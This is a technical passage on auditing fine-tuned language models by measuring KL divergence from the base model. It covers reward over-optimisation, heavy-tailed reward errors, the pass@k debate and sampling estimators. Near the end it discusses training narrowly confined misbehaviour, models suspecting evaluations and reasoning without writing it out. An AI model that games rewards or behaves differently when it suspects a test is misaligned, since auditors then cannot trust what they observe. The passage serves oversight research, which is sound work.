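A tilt multiplies base probabilities, so it cannot produce an output whose base probability is zero. But a language model gives every string some probability, so exact zeros come mostly from the software that samples from it. Top-p sampling, a common rule, keeps the most likely next tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and discards the rest.

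These zeros can mislead an auditor. Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. With a top-p threshold of 0.95, the base model never produces the third token and the tuned model sometimes does, so KL(tuned‖base) is infinite for the text that users see, although it is 0.034 nats on the full probabilities. It is safer to compare the models on their full probabilities and study the sampling rule separately.

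### The cost of making rare behaviour common

Everything else is possible at a price. Suppose the base model does something once in a million responses. The binary cost formula gives the least KL(tuned‖base) for each higher rate:

| New rate | Increase | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 0.006 |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 0.082 |
| 10% | 100,000-fold | 1.06 |
| 50% | 500,000-fold | 6.2 |
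| 100% | 1,000,000-fold | 13.8 |

Making the behaviour 10,000 times as common, so that it occurs 1% of the time, requires a smaller KL divergence than the 0.105 nats needed to eliminate refusals in a model that refuses 10% of the time. A small KL divergence therefore does not rule out a large relative change in how often a rare behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is dangerous even at a 1% rate, an auditor has to test for it directly.

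The exact optimum can make rare behaviour common. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.05, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by $e^{20}$, so a success rate of one in a million becomes 99.8%. But a training run has to sample a success before it can reinforce it. If the run samples 1,024 responses per update and the success rate is one in a million on every prompt, it needs nearly 700 updates for an even chance of producing at least one success.

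*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a particular form of this problem in GRPO. When every response in a group fails, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that a family of such algorithms makes no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. The number of samples therefore limits what training can reach in practice, though it does not affect the limit on what a tilt can reach.

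### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k with a large $k$ also counts problems that the model rarely solves.

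Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the argument with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@$k$ at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at $k$ = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

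With hundreds of tries, a model might reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 solved problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's success on GSM8K, but the check on harder competition problems covered only a handful.

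They also argued that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model, because their per-token probability under the base model is about as high as that of its own most predictable solutions. They tested this on only two problems. Small per-token differences can add up, since a log-probability 0.1 nats lower per token makes a 1,000-token solution $e^{100}$ times less likely.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) took the opposing view, arguing that reinforcement learning can substantially extend a model's reasoning in areas where the base model has had little training. Their training recipe, ProRL, runs GRPO for a long time with a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model. Four of the ProRL team then joined Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) in testing the resulting models for *The Invisible Leash*, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 tries per question.

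Wu and colleagues counted which questions each model solved at least once. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that its base model solved. Of the 48, 39 were outside mathematics. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version raised accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model solved every question within 2,048 tries. On puzzles about counting legs, it raised accuracy from 4% to 28%, yet after 1,024 tries the base model had solved 40% of the questions and the trained model 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of tries tested, so Liu and colleagues' claim holds on some tasks for these numbers of tries.

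Even those gains may lie within the base model's reach. If a model fails all 8,192 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Raising that rate to 96% would take only 7.4 nats of relative entropy. So pass@k can confirm that a solution is within the base model's reach, but can't rule it out.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least one. Wu and colleagues prove from this that pass@k can't fall at any $k$. If reinforcement learning had ended at a tilt by correctness, the trained models would have shown no drop in pass@k, apart from chance differences between samples. The narrowing that both groups found is therefore a sign that training did not end at this tilt. Decoding may account for some of the narrowing, since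 the proof assumes sampling from the full probabilities and Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling at a reduced temperature.

Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the narrowing. Yue and colleagues tried one with β = 0.001 and found about the same pass@1 as without it, but a much lower pass@128. At the exact optimum for that β, the odds of a correct answer would be $e^{1000}$ times the base odds, which would make almost every answer correct, so this run ended far from that optimum.

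Training on solutions from another source has a different effect. Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a mathematics dataset with reinforcement learning and, separately, trained the same model on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model solved 40.8% of the problems on a single try, and the supervised model solved 36.0%. After 256 tries, however, the reinforcement-trained model had solved 55.1%, the base model 63.2%, and the supervised model 66.9%. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base at every number of tries $k$.

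Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of these, then ran GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. This shows that a few outside examples can extend what training can reach. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could have done so alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found.

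In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its GRPO-trained version side by side on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. For the four-billion-parameter model, they used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions.

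| Model | Tries | Base | Trained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| | 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| | 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 19.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| | 256 | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

The combination kept most of the gain in accuracy and solved more problems at 256 tries than the trained model did. For the smaller model, the 95% interval for that lead runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points. The lead over the base model is less certain, since its interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7. These results suggest that the trained model learned useful choices that its narrow sampling partly hides, so its pass@256 understates what training added. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have found solutions that the base model could never produce.

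On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly raises the frequency of solutions that the base model can already find, and usually loses a few of them. The studies used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mainly tested problems with short, checkable answers, so they don't show what much larger runs on long tasks can achieve.

### Answers with equal rewards

Even a perfect training run doesn't change the relative probability of two correct answers that earn the same reward. If the base model gives two such answers in a ratio of 9 to 1, the tilted model gives them in the same ratio for every β. They become equally likely only if the rarer answer's reward is higher by β ln 9, or about 2.2β.

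In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build on this by arguing that the objective itself causes trained models to lose variety. When two answers have the same reward, lowering β doesn't raise the odds of the rarer one against the other. When rewards differ even slightly, a small enough β concentrates almost all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by $e^{100}$, about $10^{43}$.

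Between these cases, whether the optimum favours the more common answer or the higher-reward one depends on β. In one simulation, the base model's log-probabilities for two answers are −4.05 and −5.95, and their rewards are 0.75 and 1.00, respectively. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. A higher β makes the common answer more likely than the higher-reward one, and a lower β does the reverse.

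In their simplest experiment with a language model, they asked a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. After ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one of the runs gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The exact optimum would have kept the base model's original odds, so unless the base model hardly ever gave a 2, training destroyed variety that the objective would have kept. Any run that settled on 2 reversed the base model's preference, which no value of β can do when the rewards are equal.

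*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counteracting term that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. Rare correct answers then count for more, and training aims to give each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. The paper's explanation of the collapse is reasonable for training without a penalty, but when there is one, the exact optimum preserves the base model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded answers, though training may not reach it.

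Others have suggested replacing the penalty. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using other measures of distance from the reference model to stop pass@k from falling. The measures they consider, called f-divergences, add up a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, weighted by $\pi_0$. At an optimum where every response has some probability,

$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right) = \frac{r(y) - \mu}{\beta},$$

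where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If $f$ is strictly convex, responses with equal rewards have equal ratios. Changing the divergence therefore can't balance two equally good answers at the exact optimum. It may still help training to keep the variety that the base model has.

#### Changing the reward or the regulariser

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. They pick a threshold for a good response, and find the good response $z$ that the base model is most likely to give. Every other good response $y$ then gets the reward

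$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The extra term cancels the base model's preference for $z$, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the 9-to-1 example, it adds β ln 9 to the rarer answer's reward. With this change, many runs on the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative requests and scored its answers with a reward model they hadn't used in training. RLOO is a method similar to GRPO.

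| Training | Reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| Rescaled, KL(tuned‖base) | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| Rescaled, KL(base‖tuned) | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds, so at most the last row shows a clear improvement in variety. Measured by meaning, every trained model was less varied than the base. In two drug-design tasks, rescaling found somewhat more high-scoring molecules on average, but the molecules were no more varied in their overall structure.

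Giving every acceptable string equal probability is a poor goal for long, open-ended text. The base model gives a fluent solution higher probability than a garbled one, and the rescaled reward cancels that preference along with the unwanted ones. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a page of nonsense that ends with the right number scores as well as a clear proof. Because there are far more such pages than clear proofs, an exact optimum would consist mostly of nonsense, though real training stops well short of this.

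Preference-matching regularisation aims instead to give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. In the three-response example, C scores one point more than B, so annotators choose C over B 73% of the time. Among answers that are either B or C, the tilt with β = 1 gives C only 47.5% of the time, because the base model favours B. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes the base model from the optimum, which becomes proportional to $e^{r}$. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, so C makes up 73% of the answers that are either B or C. Again, only the reward model then keeps out the gibberish that the base model would have made unlikely.

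### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Developers use the KL penalty to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can't do this if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. A model can then have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, yet be no better than the base model.

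Suppose that scores are never negative and that the base model scores above $M$ with probability $M^{-\alpha}$, where α is greater than 1 so that the mean is finite. Scale up the responses that score above $M$ until their total probability is $M^{-1/2}$, and scale down the rest to compensate. The mean score is now at least $M \times M^{-1/2} = \sqrt{M}$. The KL divergence satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\|\text{base}) \le M^{-1/2}\log\frac{M^{-1/2}}{M^{-\alpha}} = \left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)\frac{\log M}{\sqrt{M}},$$

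which goes to zero as $M$ grows. For α = 2:

| M | Share of responses above M | Mean score, at least | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0027 |

In the last row, only one response in 10,000 has a huge score. If those scores are errors, the average quality of the model's responses has hardly changed.

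A tilt by the score can't produce this model. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the tilt doesn't exist. The model in the table is instead a tilt by whether the score is above $M$. A finite set of responses has a highest score, so it can't strictly have a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues argue that the result still matters if scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

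With light tails, a small KL allows only a small gain in the mean score. If the errors are also independent of true quality, training on the score raises true quality, because the factor $e^{(\text{quality}+\text{error})/\beta}$ splits into two independent parts and the optimum tilts the distribution of quality by $e^{\text{quality}/\beta}$ alone. Kwa and colleagues state that true quality can rise without limit as β falls, if nothing else bounds it. This requires Z to be finite at every β, which holds for normally distributed errors but not for exponentially distributed ones, although their definition counts both as light-tailed.

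Independence is a strong assumption. In an example adapted from one of theirs, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. Errors average zero at every level of quality, but their standard deviation is 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and there are no errors outside that range. Very high scores then almost always come from errors on mediocre responses. As we demand higher scores, the average quality of the responses that achieve them levels off at about 1.

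#### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a model built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for the random strings. Starling's scores for the random strings were harder to classify.

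Samples of this size give little information about events rarer than one in 10,000, so the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. Their best string scored only 1.9 points above the Llama average, and Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of relative entropy and raise the mean score by about 0.02, whereas the heavy-tailed result requires a large increase in score for little relative entropy.

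These findings suggest that the catastrophe is unlikely with similar reward models. But the search covered a tiny part of the space, both models are small by current standards, and other rewards may behave differently. Financial returns, for instance, have heavy tails, and capping a trading agent's reward to avoid the problem would teach it to ignore very large gains and losses. Kwa and colleagues also note that heavy-tailed errors make a bad outcome possible but not certain, because training might raise the score in other ways.

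#### The effect of ordinary errors

Light-tailed errors can still make training counterproductive. Let $\hat r$ be the reward that training uses and $r$ the reward that developers actually want. The covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives the real gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r, \frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{\hat Z}\right),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the tilt by $\hat r$ and $\hat Z$ is its partition function. Training helps only if the responses that it makes more likely tend to be better.

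In the three-response example, suppose C merely fools the reward model, and its true reward is 0 instead of 2. The rewards for A and B are correct. The true average is then just the probability of B:

| β | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| no tilt | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.379 |
| 0.5 | 1.587 | 0.268 |
| 0.25 | 1.944 | 0.052 |

The measured reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. This over-optimisation occurs at the exact optimum, with bounded rewards and no training failure.

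We can also calculate how much of the intended objective the errors cost. Let $e = \hat r - r$ be the error, and $\pi^*$ the tilt by the true reward. By the shortfall identity, the loss is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[e^{e/\beta}\right].$$

If the reward model makes the same error on every response, the two terms cancel and the error causes no loss. With β = 1, the example gives 0.686 − 0.352 = 0.334. The tuned model scores 0.082 on the intended objective, less than the base model's 0.300. An auditor can estimate the real gain from base samples alone, but needs a trusted measure of quality, such as careful human ratings.

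### Changes that the chosen statistic cannot explain

Tilting by one statistic doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs that have the same value of that statistic, so tilting by whether an output is a refusal can't make refusals curter. Adding a second statistic that measures curtness would allow that change.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different statistic, the base model's own log-probability of a response. They used power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025, to approximate the distribution obtained by raising each base probability to the fourth power and renormalising. This is a tilt by that log-probability with a multiplier of 3. On MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. On the AIME problems it gave no consistent gain. The sampler is approximate and often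 fell into repetition on long answers, which may explain some of the failure. Still, the results give little support to the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's existing preferences.

The trained four-billion-parameter model also often opened with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, so a tilt by correctness would favour the word. By the token formula, the tilt multiplies the probability of an opening by at most the success rate after that opening divided by the overall success rate. On a question with these average rates, that limit is about 1.3.

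"Alright" was not the base model's most likely opening on any of the problems, so its probability was at most one half, and a factor of 1.3 could raise it to about two thirds at most. The factor would be larger on some questions, but it is hard to see how correctness alone could make the opening almost universal, so something else in training must have established the habit.

An auditor who noticed the habit could add it to the list of statistics. Most of the other changes would be harder to list. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 places where the trained model's token replaced the base model's in successful solutions to hard problems. About 2% involved "Alright", "Wait" and similar words, and 75% were ordinary changes of wording.

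## Measuring how far the tuned model has moved

Relative entropy reflects every change in a model's probabilities, including small changes in wording that nobody would think to list. An auditor can therefore measure the total change before working out what changed.

### Estimating the total from samples

Shah and colleagues describe the exact value of KL(tuned‖base) as intractable, but an auditor can estimate it from a sample of the tuned model's responses:

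1. Fix the two models, the prompts and the decoding settings. Both models should use the same tokeniser and receive exactly the same text, including any hidden instructions from the developer.
2. Draw responses from the tuned model at temperature 1, the setting that leaves its probabilities unchanged, without discarding unlikely tokens.
3. For each response, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the tuned model, do the same under the base model, and subtract the second total from the first.
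4. Average these log-ratios. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of responses.
5. Draw responses from the base model and average the log-ratio with its sign reversed, which estimates KL(base‖tuned).

The totals in step 3 should include the end marker, because fine-tuning often changes when a model stops. Here are eight made-up responses from a tuned model, each to a different prompt:

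| Tokens | Log-probability, tuned | Log-probability, base | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −96.2 | −104.9 | 8.7 |
| 85 | −61.0 | −66.4 | 5.4 |
| 210 | −171.5 | −186.1 | 14.6 |
| 40 | −30.3 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| 150 | −118.8 | −128.0 | 9.2 |
| 95 | −70.1 | −77.3 | 7.2 |
| 175 | −140.6 | −151.7 | 11.1 |
| 125 | −99.4 | −107.8 | 8.4 |

The average log-ratio is 8.0 nats. The standard deviation is 4.4, so the standard error is 4.4/√8, or about 1.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 2,000 responses. The 40-token response has a negative log-ratio because the base model was more likely to write it than the tuned model was. Single log-ratios can be negative even though relative entropy can't, and leaving out the negative ones would bias the estimate upwards.

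Step 5 matters because the tuned model's responses rarely show what it has stopped doing. If tuning has nearly eliminated one of the base model's habits, some samples from the base model will still show that habit, and those samples will have large log-ratios. The two estimates also help check training, because for an exact tilt, the gain in average reward equals β times their sum.

The simple standard error is too small when several responses share a prompt, because some prompts have much larger log-ratios than others. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 nats between prompts and 4 nats among responses to the same prompt. With 2,000 prompts and one response each, the standard error is $\sqrt{(36+16)/2000} = 0.16$. With the same number of responses spread over 200 prompts, ten each, it is $\sqrt{36/200 + 16/2000} = 0.43$. Using more prompts therefore makes the overall estimate more precise,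 though sampling more responses per prompt helps identify which prompts changed.

### Response length

The total is a sum of the changes at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. No term can be negative, so longer responses tend to have a larger total. If fine-tuning changes every next-token distribution by 0.05 nats, the total is 5 nats for 100-token responses and 50 nats for 1,000-token responses. Without a per-token figure, a model that merely writes longer answers could look more heavily modified.

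The eight responses contain 1,000 tokens, so the change is 64/1,000 = 0.064 nats per token. Averaging the eight per-response rates instead gives 0.057, because short responses then count as much as long ones. An auditor should state which method they used.

A per-token average can also obscure a change at one position. If the first token settles whether the model refuses, raising the refusal rate from 10% to 50% puts all 0.51 nats on that token. Averaged over 500 tokens, this is 0.001 nats per token, which looks negligible. An audit needs the per-response total as well as the per-token average, also because the total is what should be compared with the minimum relative entropy needed to satisfy a moment constraint.

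If the software stops each response at a length limit, the estimate covers only the text up to that limit, and the KL of complete responses may be larger. When a model uses tools, the auditor should score only the tokens the model wrote. A search engine's reply to a given query has the same probability whichever model sent the query, so it cancels out of the log-ratio.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

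A temperature of $T$ raises every next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalises. Changing the temperature changes both models' distributions, and so the KL between them. In the example where the base model refuses 10% of the time and the tuned model 50%, assume again that the first token determines whether a model refuses. At a temperature of 0.5, the base model's refusal rate falls to 1.2% while the tuned model's stays at 50%, and the KL rises from 0.51 to 1.52 nats. In the limit of zero temperature, each model always picks its most likely token, so the KL is zero if the two models give the same response and infinite if they don't.

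Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another doesn't measure KL. Suppose the tuned model refuses 30% of the time and the base model 10%, so KL(tuned‖base) is 0.154 nats. If an auditor samples the tuned model at a temperature of 0.5, only 15.5% of its responses are refusals. Averaging the log-ratios scored at temperature 1 over those responses gives −0.042 nats, but relative entropy can't be negative.

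An infinite KL is hard to avoid under top-p sampling when responses are long. If the base model's top-p rule would discard 1% of the tuned model's tokens, and these tokens occur independently, 63% of 100-token responses contain at least one. To describe the models as users encounter them, an auditor can still compare refusal rates and other behaviours under the deployed settings, and report how many of the tuned model's responses the base model could not have produced.

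### Several stages of training

Developers often fine-tune a model in stages. If $\pi_1$ is the model after one stage and $\pi_2$ the final model, then for every response

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + \log\frac{\pi_1(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

Averaging both terms over the final model's responses divides KL(final‖base) between the stages. Measuring each stage's own KL and adding the results generally gives a different total, as refusal rates show:

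| Refusal rates: base, middle, final | KL(middle‖base) | KL(final‖middle) | Sum | KL(final‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.154 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.511 |
| 10%, 50%, 10% | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.879 | 0 |

In the first row, the log-ratio method assigns 0.424 nats to the earlier stage and 0.087 to the later one. In the second row, it assigns −0.368 and +0.368, because the later stage undid the earlier one. The separate KLs do add up to the total KL in special cases, such as when the middle model is the projection of the final one.

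Averaging KLs to different starting points is also misleading. A lemma in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that the weighted average equals the KL to a single blended model plus a constant that depends only on how much the starting models differ. If one possible base model refuses 10% of the time and the other 50%, no tuned model can have an average KL below 0.11 nats. An auditor who isn't sure which checkpoint training started from should report each KL separately.

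A training stage that accounts for a given number of nats in one model might have had a different effect on another. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. Part of that difference would appear in the log-ratios for the fine-tuning stage, even though its data were identical.

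### Why reweighting base samples fails for large changes

An auditor can reuse a large stored batch of base responses by reweighting them, as in fitting multipliers, but with the weight $w = \pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)$ for each response. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling.

The method works only if the batch contains the kinds of responses that the tuned model usually gives. Those typically have a log-ratio near KL(tuned‖base), so they are about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ times less likely under the base model. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient when the log-ratio doesn't vary much around its average. That is about 150 samples at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 and 500 million at 20. Dividing by the total weight, as auditors must when they know the weights only up to a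 constant factor, doesn't change the requirement.

Variation in the log-ratio makes the threshold less precise. In the eight-response example, $e^8$ is about 3,000, but the log-ratio's standard deviation of 4.4 nats corresponds to a factor of about 80 in either direction. An auditor might therefore need a few hundred thousand base samples to estimate an average that they could estimate directly from a few hundred tuned samples.

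The variance of the weights is a poor guide to whether the batch is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that amounts to 100 choices between two options, where the sampling distribution picks one option 50% of the time and the target picks it 70% of the time. The KL is 8.2 nats, so the estimate should start to become accurate at around 3,700 samples. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large. Until high-weight outcomes appear in the batch, all the weights are close to zero, and so is their variance.

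#### Effective sample size

A better warning sign is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of responses that contribute to the weighted average. Let $\lambda_i$ be the weights of $N$ responses after rescaling them to add up to one. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses

$$\mathrm{ESS} = N e^{-\hat D}, \qquad \hat D = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log(N\lambda_i).$$

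If all $N$ responses have equal weight, the effective size is $N$. If one response among 1,000 has 90% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective size is only 2.8. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a related test that takes the largest weight as a share of the total and averages it over repeated batches. They give 0.01 as an example of a small enough average.

Neither test can detect what the sample has missed. Suppose the base model gives a secret password once in 100,000 responses, the tuned model gives it half the time, and their other responses have the same relative probabilities. A batch of 1,000 base responses will probably not contain the password. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, although the true KL is 5.1 nats. If the auditor knows the exact weights, their average will reveal the problem, because it will be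 0.5 when it should be close to 1. A few responses from the tuned model would reveal it too.

The quantity $\hat D$ estimates KL(tuned‖base), but it can't exceed $\log N$, however large the true value is. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that its expected value is less than the true KL plus log 2 (0.69 nats) at every sample size. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess over the true KL is nearer 0.15 nats.

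This estimate can therefore be far too low on average but not far too high, which makes it useful as a lower bound. If its expected value is 6 nats, the true KL must be more than 5.3. In simulations by Phan and colleagues, the average of 64 batches was very close to the expected value. They also proved that sampling base responses in proportion to their weights gives a distribution no farther from the base model than the target is. An auditor who used these responses in place of the tuned model's would tend to underestimate the change.

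#### When reweighting works well

Reweighting still works for small changes. Whether it can fit a projection depends on the projection's KL from the base model, not the tuned model's. If the tuned model is 8 nats from the base model but the only constraint raises refusals from 10% to 50%, the projection is 0.51 nats away and an ordinary batch is enough to fit it.

Reweighting the base model's responses can also measure a behaviour that training has made very rare. Suppose 10% of the base model's responses to some prompt are harmful, and fine-tuning cuts this to one in 100,000 without changing the mix of harmful responses. Estimating the new rate to within about 10% takes ten million responses from the tuned model, but only about 1,000 reweighted responses from the base model.

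A theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis explains the saving. The sample size depends on the KL between the tuned model's harmful responses and all of the base model's responses, which here is only log 10. The saving shrinks or disappears if the remaining harmful responses are of a kind the base model hardly ever gave. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes a gap in Chatterjee and Diaconis's approach with a necessary and sufficient condition.

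### The choice of prompts

More samples reduce the standard error but can't correct a poor choice of prompts, which is the main threat to the measurement's validity. Suppose fine-tuning changes the responses to 990 prompts by 0.1 nats each and the responses to ten medical prompts by 30 nats each. The average is about 0.4 nats, the same as for a model that changed by 0.4 nats on every prompt. The same difficulty arises in the proofs in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, which limit the KL averaged over prompts but need a separate assumption to limit how much more probable any one response can become.

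A random sample may also miss the affected prompts. If one in 1,000 user prompts is affected, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no affected prompts.

Researchers can try to produce such models deliberately. *Selective Generalization*, a forum post, describes training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics too. The researchers tried to confine the misbehaviour to medical questions by adding about 300 examples of good behaviour. An audit that used only general prompts could miss most of what such training did.

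Narrow changes also occur when developers want broad ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. In other experiments, however, Anthropic found that training Claude on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its results on alignment tests that looked nothing like the stories, so the auditor can't test only the topics that training covered.

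An audit therefore needs one set of prompts drawn at random from real use and other sets on particular topics, including topics in the training data if the developer will disclose them. The auditor should report a KL for each set, along with the median and highest values across prompts. Pooling the sets would make the result depend on how many prompts of each kind the auditor happened to include.

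Another problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test. But if it does, log-ratios from obvious test prompts may be poor evidence of its behaviour in ordinary use.

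An auditor could compare responses that mention a test with those that don't. But if the model mentions a test in 96% of responses, only about 40 in 1,000 don't, and the model might have suspected a test in some of those without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Real users' prompts, with personal details removed, are less likely to look like a test.

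### Access to probabilities

An outside auditor can estimate the total KL only with suitable access to both models:

| Access | What the auditor can estimate |
|---|---|
| Text from both models | Rates of chosen behaviours, and a lower bound on each KL |
| The tuned model's log-probabilities for its own responses, and the base model's for text that the auditor supplies | KL(tuned‖base) |
| Text from the base model, and the tuned model's log-probabilities for it | KL(base‖tuned), if the base model's log-probabilities are also available |
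| Every next-token probability from both models | Both KLs with less noise, and the change at each position |
| The same access to intermediate checkpoints | Each stage's share of the change |

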